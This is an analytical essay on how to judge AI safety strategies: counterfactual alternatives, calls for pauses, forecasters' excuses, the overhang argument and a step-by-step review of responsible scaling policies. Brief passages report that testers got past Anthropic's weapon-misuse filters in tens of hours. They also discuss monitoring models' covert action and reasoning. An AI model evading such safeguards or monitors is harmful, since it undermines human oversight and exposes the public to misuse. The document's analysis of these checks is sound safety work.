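Claims that something was bound to happen also need to be checked against the alternatives, because they imply that every feasible alternative would have led to the same outcome. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) ask whether this was true of the rivalry between the United States and China in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* A planner who takes an AI race between the two countries as given has in effect answered yes, and should be able to say which alternatives they considered.

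### Whether alignment researchers had a better route

One reader replied to Ngo with the starting hypothesis that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If this is right, the reader says, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake, because there may have been no feasible route with a much better ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress. In that case, the chosen plan did badly, but no plan in the other rows of the table would have done much better.

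*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that aiming an AI requires understanding it better, which also shows you how to make it more capable. Someone nearby can then take that insight and use it to advance capabilities. It concludes that finishing the alignment work before the capabilities arrive is no longer a feasible plan.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, from early 2023, accepts an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI had about 7 people on its scalable alignment team and about 400 overall. So few safety researchers could hardly have kept their insights from everyone else. But because the field was so small, moving 30 people from one kind of work to another would have shifted a tenth of it.

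The reply goes too far as a claim about the ratio, because safety researchers could easily have done less to advance capabilities. MIRI kept its research secret by default for fear of speeding up AI, and others could have done the same or chosen less useful topics. Their ratio would have improved even if they had learned little about alignment. The main disagreement is whether that would have been a better outcome. People who mainly want more time will think so, while people who think AGI was coming soon anyway will prefer more alignment research, even if it speeds up capabilities.

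Ngo's preferred alternative is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it is to have beliefs and goals and act on them. It was feasible, since MIRI was doing it, but its benefits are in doubt. One mathematician whose early result Ngo praises replied that the field has little connection to the AI systems companies are building now, and that he works on it because it is fun. Others asked what discovery in the field would help with alignment but not with capabilities. Ngo says he has some intuitions about this but admits a deep gap in his argument.

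Another alternative would have been a smaller change, because the same people could have kept the same jobs and worked on different problems. One commenter on Ngo's second post argued that companies will sooner or later fix any safety problem that customers and politicians can see. On this view, solving such a problem early gains little, so researchers should have spent those years on problems that nobody had a commercial reason to solve. A second commenter pointed out that a problem can be visible enough for a company to spend money on it but not visible enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. In that case, the early work on visible problems was worth something.

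### A world without the safety-minded companies

Other readers asked Ngo to compare the present with a world in which people who worry about AI had stayed out of the companies. One argued that Anthropic had done more good alignment work than its replacement would have done by the time AI was equally capable. This reader added that a leading company now worries about an AI takeover and would probably support a pause.

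Imagining history without Anthropic requires deciding what its founders do instead. If they stay at OpenAI, it is a strong company with more cautious people and one fewer rival. If they leave AI altogether, OpenAI loses them and doesn't have to compete with Anthropic. A third possibility is that a less careful company fills the gap, which needs some evidence that such a company was ready to do so. Elon Musk's xAI is a fair candidate for later years, but it did not exist until 2023.

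Comparing worlds with and without Anthropic at equal AI capability leaves out any extra months for research or regulation, since AI would probably reach the same level later without Anthropic. A fair evaluator would compare the two worlds both at equal capability and on the same date.

Ngo declined to make this calculation, as he did with Sam Marks of Anthropic, but he would trust the company more if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment. He also suspects that a company convinced of its own good intentions will always conclude that losing ground would be bad for the world, and so will keep putting off the sacrifice that was supposed to justify its existence. This prediction can be tested against what such companies do.

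Marks hoped Ngo could describe another kind of work that was better than the present kind in every respect, because then nobody would need to estimate what the present kind had achieved. A plan that is at least as good as another in every column of the table, and better in one, is a safe choice whatever the probabilities are. Marks didn't see such an alternative, and none of the three plans beats another in this way.

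### Plans that fail gracefully

Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer, objected that MIRI's strategy was no better than those Ngo criticized. Around 2013, MIRI planned to build a self-improving but friendly AI with a small team that might include a single philosopher. Dai said that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. Dai had no document from that year, so he relied on the earlier statements, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former employee's account of MIRI recruiting people for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by then MIRI was turning to a more limited AI that would perform one decisive task.

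But Ngo's main answer was that MIRI had "the kind of plan that failed gracefully". The plan's first step was to work out the theory, whereas other groups spent money and computing power on systems they didn't understand. When MIRI failed to work out the theory, it had lost some years and donations, but the world was not much worse off.

A plan fails gracefully if the result is still tolerable when the assumption behind it is wrong. Suppose the funder in the table was too confident and the real chance of fast progress was 50 percent, with slow and stalled progress in the same ratio as before. The expected value of Y drops from 4.8 to 3.4, while that of X drops from 4.6 to 3.9. Y was the better choice on the odds she believed, but the error in those odds lowers X's expected value by only about half as much. Planners for superintelligence have good reason to doubt their odds, so they should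 be willing to give up a little expected value for this protection.

Dai replied by asking Ngo to suppose that MIRI had solved the theory. A small, confident team would then have gone on to the dangerous part of the plan, where an error could have been fatal for everyone. The plan could therefore have failed harmlessly at the first step or perhaps disastrously at the last. Anyone judging it as of 2013 has to weigh both failures by how likely each seemed then, even though we now know the harmless one happened. Ngo could answer, as he believes, that a team with a real theory of intelligence would also have become much less confused about strategy, but MIRI never got far enough to test this.

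Graceful failure can't be the only standard either, because a plan to do nothing meets it perfectly. The river town's flood barrier would have failed less gracefully than a warning system, because if water had come over the top, the council would have spent eight times as much for nothing. The barrier was still the right purchase given a 40 percent chance of a flood.

Ngo also applies the idea to governments. He thinks justified trust between the main actors, such as rival companies or the US and China, is the only goal in AI governance reliable enough to plan backwards from. Failed efforts to build trust seldom do much damage. He is warier of a pause in AI development, which he thinks could be extremely good, but governments could easily carry it out in very bad ways, for instance by concentrating power in a few hands.

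### Calling for a pause earlier

The question of whether AI safety groups should have called for a pause years before they did combines two options, calling for a pause and getting one. Anyone could have published a call at any time, but the people making it did not control whether companies or governments would listen.

The one real case for comparison is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading lab paused. ChatGPT had been famous for four months, and the public had never paid so much attention to AI. A similar letter in 2019 or 2020 would almost certainly have achieved less.

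Expert opinion was another obstacle. A comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that a treaty to stop AI becomes much likelier if technical experts support it, and that they would have to believe both in the risk and that stopping is better than trying hard to solve alignment. The comment treats agreement about the risk as nearly complete, with Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton all convinced. In 2020 only Russell was saying such things prominently. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, recalls that the company steered researchers towards answering questions about extinction by saying that such worries came from science fiction.

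Public support is still thin in 2026. Campaigners want 100,000 people to pledge to join a march in Washington against superintelligence. They had 1,105 pledges on June 19 and 1,221 on August 11, and at that rate reaching the goal would take more than 120 years. The pledge count understates sympathy for a pause, because promising to travel to a march is much more demanding than agreeing with its aims, but politicians do notice who turns up.

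One advantage of an early pause was that very few organisations would have had to take part. If the few people who were building large language models around 2020 had publicly refused to scale them up, they might have achieved what would take a treaty today. This is the best version of the criticism because it requires only a fairly small change to history. But it is hard to trace the steps from a refusal to a pause. One reply to Ngo lists six struggles over the direction of OpenAI and counts only two as wins for the safety side. One of those wins, over the company's attempt to become fully for-profit, took pressure from Nobel laureates, advocacy groups and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A dozen researchers in 2020 had no such allies, and their employer could have replaced them, though perhaps not quickly.

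People who refused the jobs might also have lost their audience. Jan Kulveit remarks in the discussion of *What just happened?* that Kokotajlo gets a hearing partly because he joined OpenAI and then left on principle. If he had been even more principled and never joined, he would have had trouble getting noticed. Critics break the second standard when they imagine a safety community that refused the jobs from the start but is as influential as it is now, because much of that influence came from the jobs.

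This made an early call unpleasant and probably unsuccessful, but still feasible. Ngo thinks the real obstacle was fear of criticising powerful people.

The best argument against an early call is that it could have spoiled a later one. Ngo quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks that willingness to pause will have much more impact later on, and that an early voluntary pause might use it up. Ngo is sceptical, partly because he distrusts arguments for holding back now in order to do more later. The disagreement depends on how an early call affects the chance of a later pause, which some made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose a pause in 2020 would have been worth 1, and a pause when AI is close to superintelligence would be worth 5. If the early call had a 2 percent chance of success, it was worth 0.02 on its own. If it also lowered the chance of a later pause by two percentage points,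 it would have lost 0.10, five times what it gained. If it raised that chance by the same amount, it would have gained another 0.10.

So the immediate prospects of an early call for a pause hardly matter compared with whether such calls build support or wear it out. The DeepMind staffer's story is a small piece of evidence that they build it. After months of internal argument, the company became less hostile to researchers who acknowledged the risk in public, and the safety team could publish more. Opinion outside the company was shifting too, so we can't tell how much the arguing contributed. The 2023 letter doesn't seem to have discredited the idea either, since people were still seriously proposing pauses three years later. The groups that already believed in the danger in 2020 probably should have spoken up sooner, but they very likely didn't miss a chance to stop anything.

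## When these cautions become excuses

An early call for a pause would probably have failed, but almost anyone who kept quiet about a danger can say that speaking up would have been useless. Someone whose plan failed can also say that the plan's condition was never met, that its warnings prevented the disaster they described, that other people did the damage, or that every alternative was worse. Any of these may be true. But if they can always find one that fits, no event can count against the plan.

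### What experts say when they turn out wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in such excuses in the 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev's rise in the Soviet Union surprised both sides of American politics. Liberals had been sure that President Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. In his public talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled that advisers in both camps explained away their wrong predictions. He heard similar excuses about the Iraq War, such as "It almost went my way" and "I'll be proved right later". Psychologists used to call this an outcome-irrelevant learning structure, meaning that people keep the same beliefs whatever happens.

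Tetlock then spent almost twenty years collecting about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, and published the results in a 2005 book. Collins describes the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration, which is whether things given a 10 percent chance happened about 10 percent of the time. He also scored them on discrimination, which is how close the expert came to giving 100 percent to what happened and zero to what didn't.

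The experts barely beat a baseline that gave each outcome a one-third chance, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Their politics and years of experience made little difference to their accuracy, but their style of thinking did. The people Tetlock called foxes, who combine many small ideas and doubt grand theories, forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything.

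LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences that the experts used after their forecasts failed. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Defence | How it might sound about an AI plan | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed, for instance because a condition was not met | "We only said it would work if both countries let inspectors in" | The plan made the condition clear |
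| An unlikely outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have planned for that war" | The plan was working until the shock |
| It almost happened | "The bill fell two votes short" | The author gives rivals credit for near misses too |
| Only the timing was wrong | "Superintelligence is coming, just not in 2027" | The author gives a new date that could also turn out wrong |
| The future is hopelessly unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast what Beijing will do" | The author said so before making the forecast |
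| It was the right mistake | "Better to prepare too early than too late" | The author gave honest odds and argued from the costs |
| It was bad luck | "We gave it 70 percent, and such things fail three times in ten" | The author's 70 percent forecasts come true about 70 percent of the time |

Hedgehogs relied on these defences more than foxes did, especially after serious mistakes. Tetlock also calculated how far each result should have shifted an expert's beliefs under Bayes' rule. After a failed forecast, foxes moved 59 percent of that distance and hedgehogs only 19 percent. After a successful one, foxes moved 60 percent and hedgehogs 80 percent.

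Suppose one success should raise an expert's confidence in a theory by ten points and one failure should lower it by ten. A fox gains six points and loses six. A hedgehog gains eight and loses two, so after one success and one failure he is six points more confident than when he started. If this goes on, he will become more confident in his theory while being wrong half the time.

The experts also applied the defences unevenly. Many said their own failed prediction had nearly come true and so shouldn't count against them, but Collins reports that almost nobody made the same allowance for other people's failed predictions. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses and for the "right mistake". This helped the hedgehogs, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap. Some hedgehogs said the study was too short to show the long-term trends they had identified. But they disagreed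 about what those trends were, so most of them had to be wrong.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the study was too hard on experts. Tetlock asked difficult questions and offered only sensible answers, which made random guessing more successful, and experts might have looked much better if some of the options had been absurd. They were also filling in a survey with little at stake, so they may not have tried very hard. These are good reasons not to dismiss expertise, but they don't explain why the same people forgave themselves and not their rivals. Still, the study can't show whether a particular defence is false, because an outside shock does sometimes ruin a good plan.

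### The overhang argument

In AI, an overhang is a stock of some resource that could speed up progress but isn't being used yet. Suppose cheaper chips let companies train a model with ten times more computing power every two years. If companies use what they can afford, they take a tenfold step every two years, and other people have time to react to each one. If they all pause for six years while chips keep improving, the first to start again can take a thousandfold step at once instead of three tenfold steps.

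Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed this possibility in 2008. According to Ngo's history, *What just happened?*, it was only a background consideration then, but people later used it as a reason to speed up. They reasoned that making the easy advances now would leave fewer for the dangerous period later.

Ngo quotes two passages in which Paul Christiano makes the case. In the first, Christiano says that if AI agents are weak only because few people have invested in them, the neglected opportunities are "dry tinder". He expects money to rush in once agents become useful, so investing earlier should slow progress later. In the second, he says that slowing the growth of models now would make them grow faster later, starting from a lower level of spending. He would rather have the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

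The overhang argument is serious, but it doesn't always favour speed. Tom Davidson's objection to the data centres in *AI 2040* is also about an overhang, and it leads him to favour a ban on new computing capacity. The argument justifies hurrying only if some other input stays scarce. Improving algorithms early does little harm if a chip shortage will hold everyone back later, but a lot if the better algorithms attract the money to make more chips.

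Ngo's main complaint is that people chose whichever input they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would be the bottleneck. They defended faster work on algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of what AI could do, which left hardly anything that could be the bottleneck. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". Chips were the best remaining candidate, but he doubts that they were the bottleneck either, because AI has attracted so much capital. He cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies spend more on capital projects than the world invests in oil and gas production.

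He also says the argument about computing power is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always imagine a history worse than the real one. If progress is gentle, they can say that using up the overhang worked, and if it is alarmingly fast, they can say that a delay would have made it even faster.

But in the same passage Ngo says the argument is effectively dead, because many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take a "software-only singularity" seriously. In that scenario AI rapidly improves AI without needing more chips. A shortage of chips would then not have held anyone back, and everyone who sped up software to reduce the overhang would have brought the danger closer. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that people who believe in it can't consistently keep the old justification.

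These two complaints don't fit together well, since a change of view about software can't refute an argument that nothing can refute. They arise because the overhang argument has a weak version and a strong one. Nobody can refute the weak claim that some delay might have made things worse. But Christiano made the stronger claim that more investment in language models now would "significantly slow down progress later", and events can count against that. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, nearly four years after ChatGPT came out, is some evidence against his claim, but not strong evidence, because he gave no date for "later" and can say that the easy gains have not run out yet.

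People may also find an imagined worse history too convincing. Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, around the time of a Quebec independence referendum. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should. When he split the question into detailed combinations of election results, referendum results and economic trouble, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes, because each story seemed plausible once it was spelled out. So anyone who describes a disastrous leap after a delay should also estimate the chance that the delay would have helped, and check that the probabilities add up to 1. Even that may not be enough, because the foxes who corrected their totals were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

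### Warnings that have not come true yet

People often mock AI safety advocates for warning about one model after another while nothing terrible happens. Scott Alexander defends such warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 milligrams because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient now calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

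The doctor warned that a dose might kill, but never predicted that any particular dose would. Alexander applies this to SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for the largest AI models. Some opponents said that safety advocates had worried about models a hundred times smaller and then ten times smaller, and both had turned out to be safe. Alexander answers that those results are little evidence about the next size up.

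His example is the war in Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2 percent chance of leading Russia to use a tactical nuclear weapon. On another, the chance is zero. Someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely should still give the first a probability of 48.5 percent after three new types of weapon and no nuclear strike, and 45 percent after ten. If the chance on the first theory were 30 percent, those probabilities would be 26 percent and 3 percent.

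People who warn about AI usually say that the risk grows as models improve, which makes a safe record even less reassuring. Suppose a warner puts the chance of a disaster at 1 percent for one generation of models and doubles it for each new generation, while a sceptic says the chance is always zero. A listener who finds them equally credible starts with a risk of half a percent. After four safe generations, for which the warner predicted risks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 percent, she should give the warner a 46 percent chance of being right. The warner's figure for the fifth generation is 16 percent, so she should put the risk at about 7 percent, roughly fifteen times her starting estimate, even though the warner has seemed wrong four times.

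Repeated warnings that don't come true should lose much of their credibility if the warner gave high odds, or if there is no reason for the danger to keep growing. Alexander invents a character called Penny Panic, who says before every American election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators if they win. A drug must become toxic at some dose, but nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election. Suppose Penny says the chance is 90 percent, you would have said almost zero, and you think the two of you are equally likely to be right. Your estimate should start at 45 percent and fall below 0.1 percent after three terms without a dictatorship.

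Alexander thinks AI is like the drug, because it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. His comparison is convincing for misuse, since a more capable tool can do more damage. It is less obviously right for the danger that AI systems will turn against people, because safety methods may improve along with the models. If testers tried hard to provoke dangerous behaviour and found it becoming rarer in each stronger generation of models, the comparison would no longer hold for that danger.

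Alexander's example is also less useful for judging advice than for judging warnings. The doctor was right that 100 milligrams might be unsafe, but taking it might still have been sensible if the patient was dying of something the drug could cure. An advocate who stopped every new model because of a 2 percent risk would have to count what people lost by not having those models.

The doctor also never gave a number. "It might kill you" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 50 percent chance, so the patient couldn't tell how much three safe doses should have damaged the doctor's credibility. Someone who gives the odds for each step takes a risk that the doctor avoided.

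### Telling a qualification from an excuse

The most obvious check is whether the author stated the qualification beforehand. An author who wrote that a plan would fail without Chinese cooperation can use that defence much more credibly than one who thinks of it afterwards. But an author can also protect a plan by listing every way it might fail. With twelve independent caveats, each 15 percent likely to apply, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one will. The author should therefore say how likely each caveat is and what to do if it applies. The check can also be unfair to honest people who didn't foresee something, like the town council that could not have known about a dam upstream.

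Sometimes an author has a good reason not to publish beforehand. A research group may say that it thought of a way to make AI more capable and kept quiet for safety, but a group that had no such idea could say the same. In the discussion of Ngo's post, one commenter suggested publishing a hash of the idea. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but it lets people confirm later that the text hasn't changed. Another commenter had considered this but decided against it, because proving that an idea was good takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments.

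A qualification should also be specific enough to check. "The political climate changed" can excuse almost any failure, while "Congress cut the inspectors' budget by half" is either true or false. Causes are harder to check than facts. Even if Congress did cut the budget, the plan may already have been failing. Blaming the cut requires showing that the inspections were working beforehand and tracing the steps from the cut to the failure, as with any other counterfactual. A vague explanation may still be true, for example when nobody recorded why the negotiators stopped trusting each other.

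A third check is whether the author would accept the same defence from a rival. Tetlock's experts would have failed it. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 and asks for another two years should be willing to give the same extension to a sceptic who expected AI to slow down by 2027. It is easier to be fair before anyone knows who will need the excuse. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner saw no reason why reasonable people couldn't agree on fair tests of competing hypotheses about forecasting. But in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), Hanson found it disappointing and a bit suspicious that two of Tetlock's critics showed no interest in helping to design better studies.

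But people can also be consistent by excusing everyone. Collins writes that some of Tetlock's forecasters began by thinking they were good at forecasting and ended up sounding like radical sceptics about it. They could have excused their rivals too by saying that the future is unpredictable, and nobody would have had to answer for anything. The check can also mislead when the cases really differ. A campaigner with no power deserves more leniency for saying that nobody would have listened than a company that could have delayed its own product.

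It also helps to ask whether the qualification limits what its author does. Ngo recalls Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a compute overhang, meaning a surplus of computing power. That worry is also a reason not to add computing power, but Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind, but he kept the part of the argument that helped OpenAI and dropped the part that would have held it back.

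Ngo applies similar reasoning to researchers who said that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing rewards. He says that if they were afraid of reinforcement learning, they should have been very reluctant to pioneer RLHF, yet alignment researchers at all three leading companies scaled up language models and then added RLHF. He calls this significant evidence that the argument was insincere. It is weaker evidence than the chip factories, because someone could reasonably think that adding a little reinforcement learning to a language model is much safer than training an agent from scratch with it.

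Giving up money or a career for a plan is evidence of sincerity, but plenty of people have done so for plans that were wrong. Some people also risk more than others by being honest. A billionaire can lose a large bet without noticing, while a junior employee who admits that the company's plan failed may lose a job. And an author can confess to a small mistake to draw attention away from a large one.

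The AI Futures Project said in advance that its latest forecasts would be void if governments stepped in. By these checks, the advance notice is in its favour. The project would probably have to accept the same condition from rival forecasters, since a sceptic's forecast would also be hard to score if governments had stopped the research. The weak point is that it is unclear how much government action counts. A treaty that halts training clearly meets the condition, but a rule that delays each release by a month might not. If such a rule were the only intervention and superintelligence hadn't arrived by the project's date, the project could call its forecast void and its critics could call it wrong. The project could prevent this dispute by saying now how long a delay would have to be to void the forecast.

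## One plan judged step by step: buying time with voluntary commitments

In *Have we already lost?*, an April 2026 LessWrong post, a researcher says the AI safety community has not already lost but thinks that much of the plan it was following in 2024 has failed. That plan is a good one to judge from start to finish because the researcher worked on the essay that launched its central idea, defenders and critics argued about it in public before anyone knew the result, and the company that went furthest in carrying it out has published its own account of what worked.

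The plan's supporters hoped first to buy time, mainly through RSPs and agreed red lines. A less attractive option was for one company to get far enough ahead in the AI race to spend many months of its lead on safety. Researchers would then use AI that was powerful enough to double or triple their productivity but still controllable, even if only by makeshift methods. Finally, people would turn the AI's work into technical and policy solutions that would make superintelligence go well. The writer thinks this last step got the least attention and that many people hoped to improvise it.

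The post also lists what the plan took for granted:

- Nobody could halt AI development soon, but companies and governments might accept conditional commitments that allowed for pauses once the danger was real.
- People had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without help from AI.
- Fairly weak AI could do a lot of useful research, even if the methods for controlling it would fail on stronger AI.
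- Researchers could describe the technical problems precisely enough for AI to work on them.

### Whose plan it was

One reader replied that this was "the Constellation Plan", not the whole field's plan. Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley, California, where many safety researchers work. The reader added that Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, had put a lot of its effort into keeping other plans viable.

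Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, gives a similar account in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In 2023 he and many others wanted to persuade governments to slow AI down directly. He estimates that about 60 percent of the community's talent and money went instead into conditional commitments and the tests they required. Others answered that people had worked on such tests before anyone proposed RSPs, and Habryka conceded that he had overstated some of his figures. Conditional commitments were probably the largest group's plan, so people who argued for something else don't share the blame if that plan was bad.

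A 2026 description of what people thought in 2024 may be influenced by later events, so it needs checking against older documents. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which launched the idea, proposed that a company pause development if tests show that a model has passed a set limit before the protections are ready. METR hoped that more than one company would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would then criticise and improve these policies, and that regulators could eventually learn from them.

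The essay does include conditional pauses, as the post says, but it puts more weight on regulation. METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It reworded that paragraph a month after publication because readers worried that METR was offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation, but this was still long before any policy faced a serious test. The idea of using AI for alignment research was also public by then. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an AI that could do such research about as well as a person, and disbanded the team less than a year later.

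### Which assumptions held

The belief that nobody could halt AI development in the near term looks right, since the best-known call for a pause, in March 2023, stopped no leading lab. Governments mostly did not make the conditional commitments the plan relied on. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussions of safety had made little headway at the federal level. The US government's later interventions have been ad hoc, not tied to published thresholds.

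Karnofsky says that RSPs appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had just spoken out about catastrophic risks, and a British summit and an American executive order on AI were about to follow. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected much more regulation by 2026. This makes the mistake understandable, but a planner who knows that an issue has just become fashionable should allow for the possibility that attention will fade.

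The plan also relied on an assumption missing from the post's list, that tests would show clearly when a model became dangerous, and they didn't. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk of their helping to make a weapon is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it finished. Ambiguous results make it hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold at which a commitment takes effect.

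The plan's pessimism about solving alignment without AI has held up. According to the second part of *Have we already lost?*, none of the ambitious research programmes of 2024 has had major success, and AI has advanced so fast that coding could be almost completely automated by 2028. This is bad news for safety, but the plan assumed it.

Control of fairly weak AI also went better than some people expected. The third part of *Have we already lost?* concluded that models were still bad at acting covertly without much prompting, and that their written reasoning was honest enough to be useful for monitoring. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) similarly reported that more capable models were better aligned on several measures, but that alignment was not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. Both judgements could go out of date quickly. AI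 has become useful for research, but much of that help goes to making AI more capable.

The assumption that researchers can describe the problems well enough for AI to solve them is the hardest to grade, because people had put so little work into the part of the plan that depended on it.

### What the companies carried out

METR got the number of companies right. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, OpenAI followed within a few months, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies with similar frameworks by 2026. Whether the policies were "reasonably strong" is more doubtful. *Have we already lost?* ranks OpenAI's and DeepMind's policies next after Anthropic's but describes them as much less strict. Many of the others never mention ending a deployment,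 and xAI had plausibly broken its own policy by early 2026.

The best evidence that anyone carried out the plan comes from May 2025, when Anthropic first switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Its policy set out levels with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The ASL-3 safeguards include filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic switched them on although it wasn't sure that its model had crossed the threshold. So at least once, a company followed a conditional commitment at some cost when it could have claimed that the condition had not been met.

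People disagree about how much these safeguards achieve. Habryka thought anyone could get past them with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly slow a serious attacker. But his example was about a chemical weapon, and Anthropic had limited its claim to biological weapons in its announcement. One of the people who produced the example confirmed the mistake. They had later found a way around the biological filters too, but it took about 40 hours, and Anthropic fixed the weakness after they reported it.

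It is also unclear whether Anthropic met its own security standard. Karnofsky says that some people took the standard to mean that even a skilled employee with authorised access couldn't steal the weights, while others read it less strictly. He thinks Anthropic probably met the less strict version and that the stricter one was unrealistic in the time available.

Then, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 keeps the ASL-3 safeguards, but protection against theft by hostile governments is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, which would also cover unreleased models that pose significant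 extra risk.

Anthropic said it made the change because its tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself.

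Version 3.0 kept one of those thresholds for AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. Anthropic may already be close to it, depending on how one measures progress, because METR estimated in October 2026 that the company was progressing at about twice its old rate. According to Karnofsky, the old policy would have required a pause or a slowdown at that threshold. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic only to pursue the relevant goals on its list and explain its reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through four more versions by July.

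### What the policies changed

The clearest effect was inside Anthropic. Karnofsky says that researchers worked on the filters largely because the RSP required results, and that making them work took cooperation from departments with other priorities. When someone suggests weakening a safeguard, colleagues often point out that the company will have to explain the change in its next public report. Karnofsky has a stake in the policy, but his account of its successes is easier to believe because he also admits that he isn't sure the filters deserved so much effort, and worries that the focus on protecting weights drew attention away from ordinary security.

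The policies also influenced the law. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and gives those frameworks legal force. New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have similar requirements. This is close to what METR hoped for in 2023, when it called RSPs a testbed for regulation.

The laws are weaker than METR's vision, though. SB 53 requires each company to follow the framework it wrote, so xAI has to follow its own thin one, and no model has to pass an outside test. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, which leaves it free to revise the RSP. Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses.

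RSPs probably contributed to these laws, because legislators asked for a kind of document that companies were already writing. It is impossible to say how much RSPs contributed. According to METR's essay, a California state senator and the British technology minister were already discussing responsible scaling in 2023, so politicians might have asked for similar documents anyway.

There is little sign that the plan bought time, which the post says was its purpose. No leading company has paused because of an RSP, and AI progress has sped up. The policies may also have done some harm. Habryka describes people who wanted the United States to beat China to powerful AI and dismissed his warning that China would steal it. They told him that preventing theft must be possible because Anthropic had committed to it. If many strategists reasoned this way, a promise that nobody could keep made the race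 look safer than it was.

### What people foresaw in 2023

The limits of voluntary action were already known before the first RSP. Two months earlier, in July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) called self-regulation an important first step but said that governments would have to create and enforce standards.

Defenders of RSPs agreed. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described one way things could go well, though not as a forecast. Companies would promise to stop scaling at set capability levels, governments would turn the promises into law, and researchers would learn to understand models well enough to prove them safe. If researchers hadn't learned this in time, the law would block further scaling until they had. Hubinger thought companies would sign because people give up possible future gains more easily than present ones.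 That was a good reason to expect signatures, but it also suggested that companies would find the promises harder to keep once the gains were within reach.

Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), thought that very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold if companies carried them out effectively. One reader found this figure wild, because the outcome may depend mostly on how hard it is to make AI safe. Christiano also wrote that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer, and he expected security against determined governments to be extremely difficult. He wanted independent oversight of changes to Anthropic's policy, because the company could make them by publishing them and getting its own board's approval.

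In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky defended RSPs as a compromise between people who disagreed about the risk. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company.

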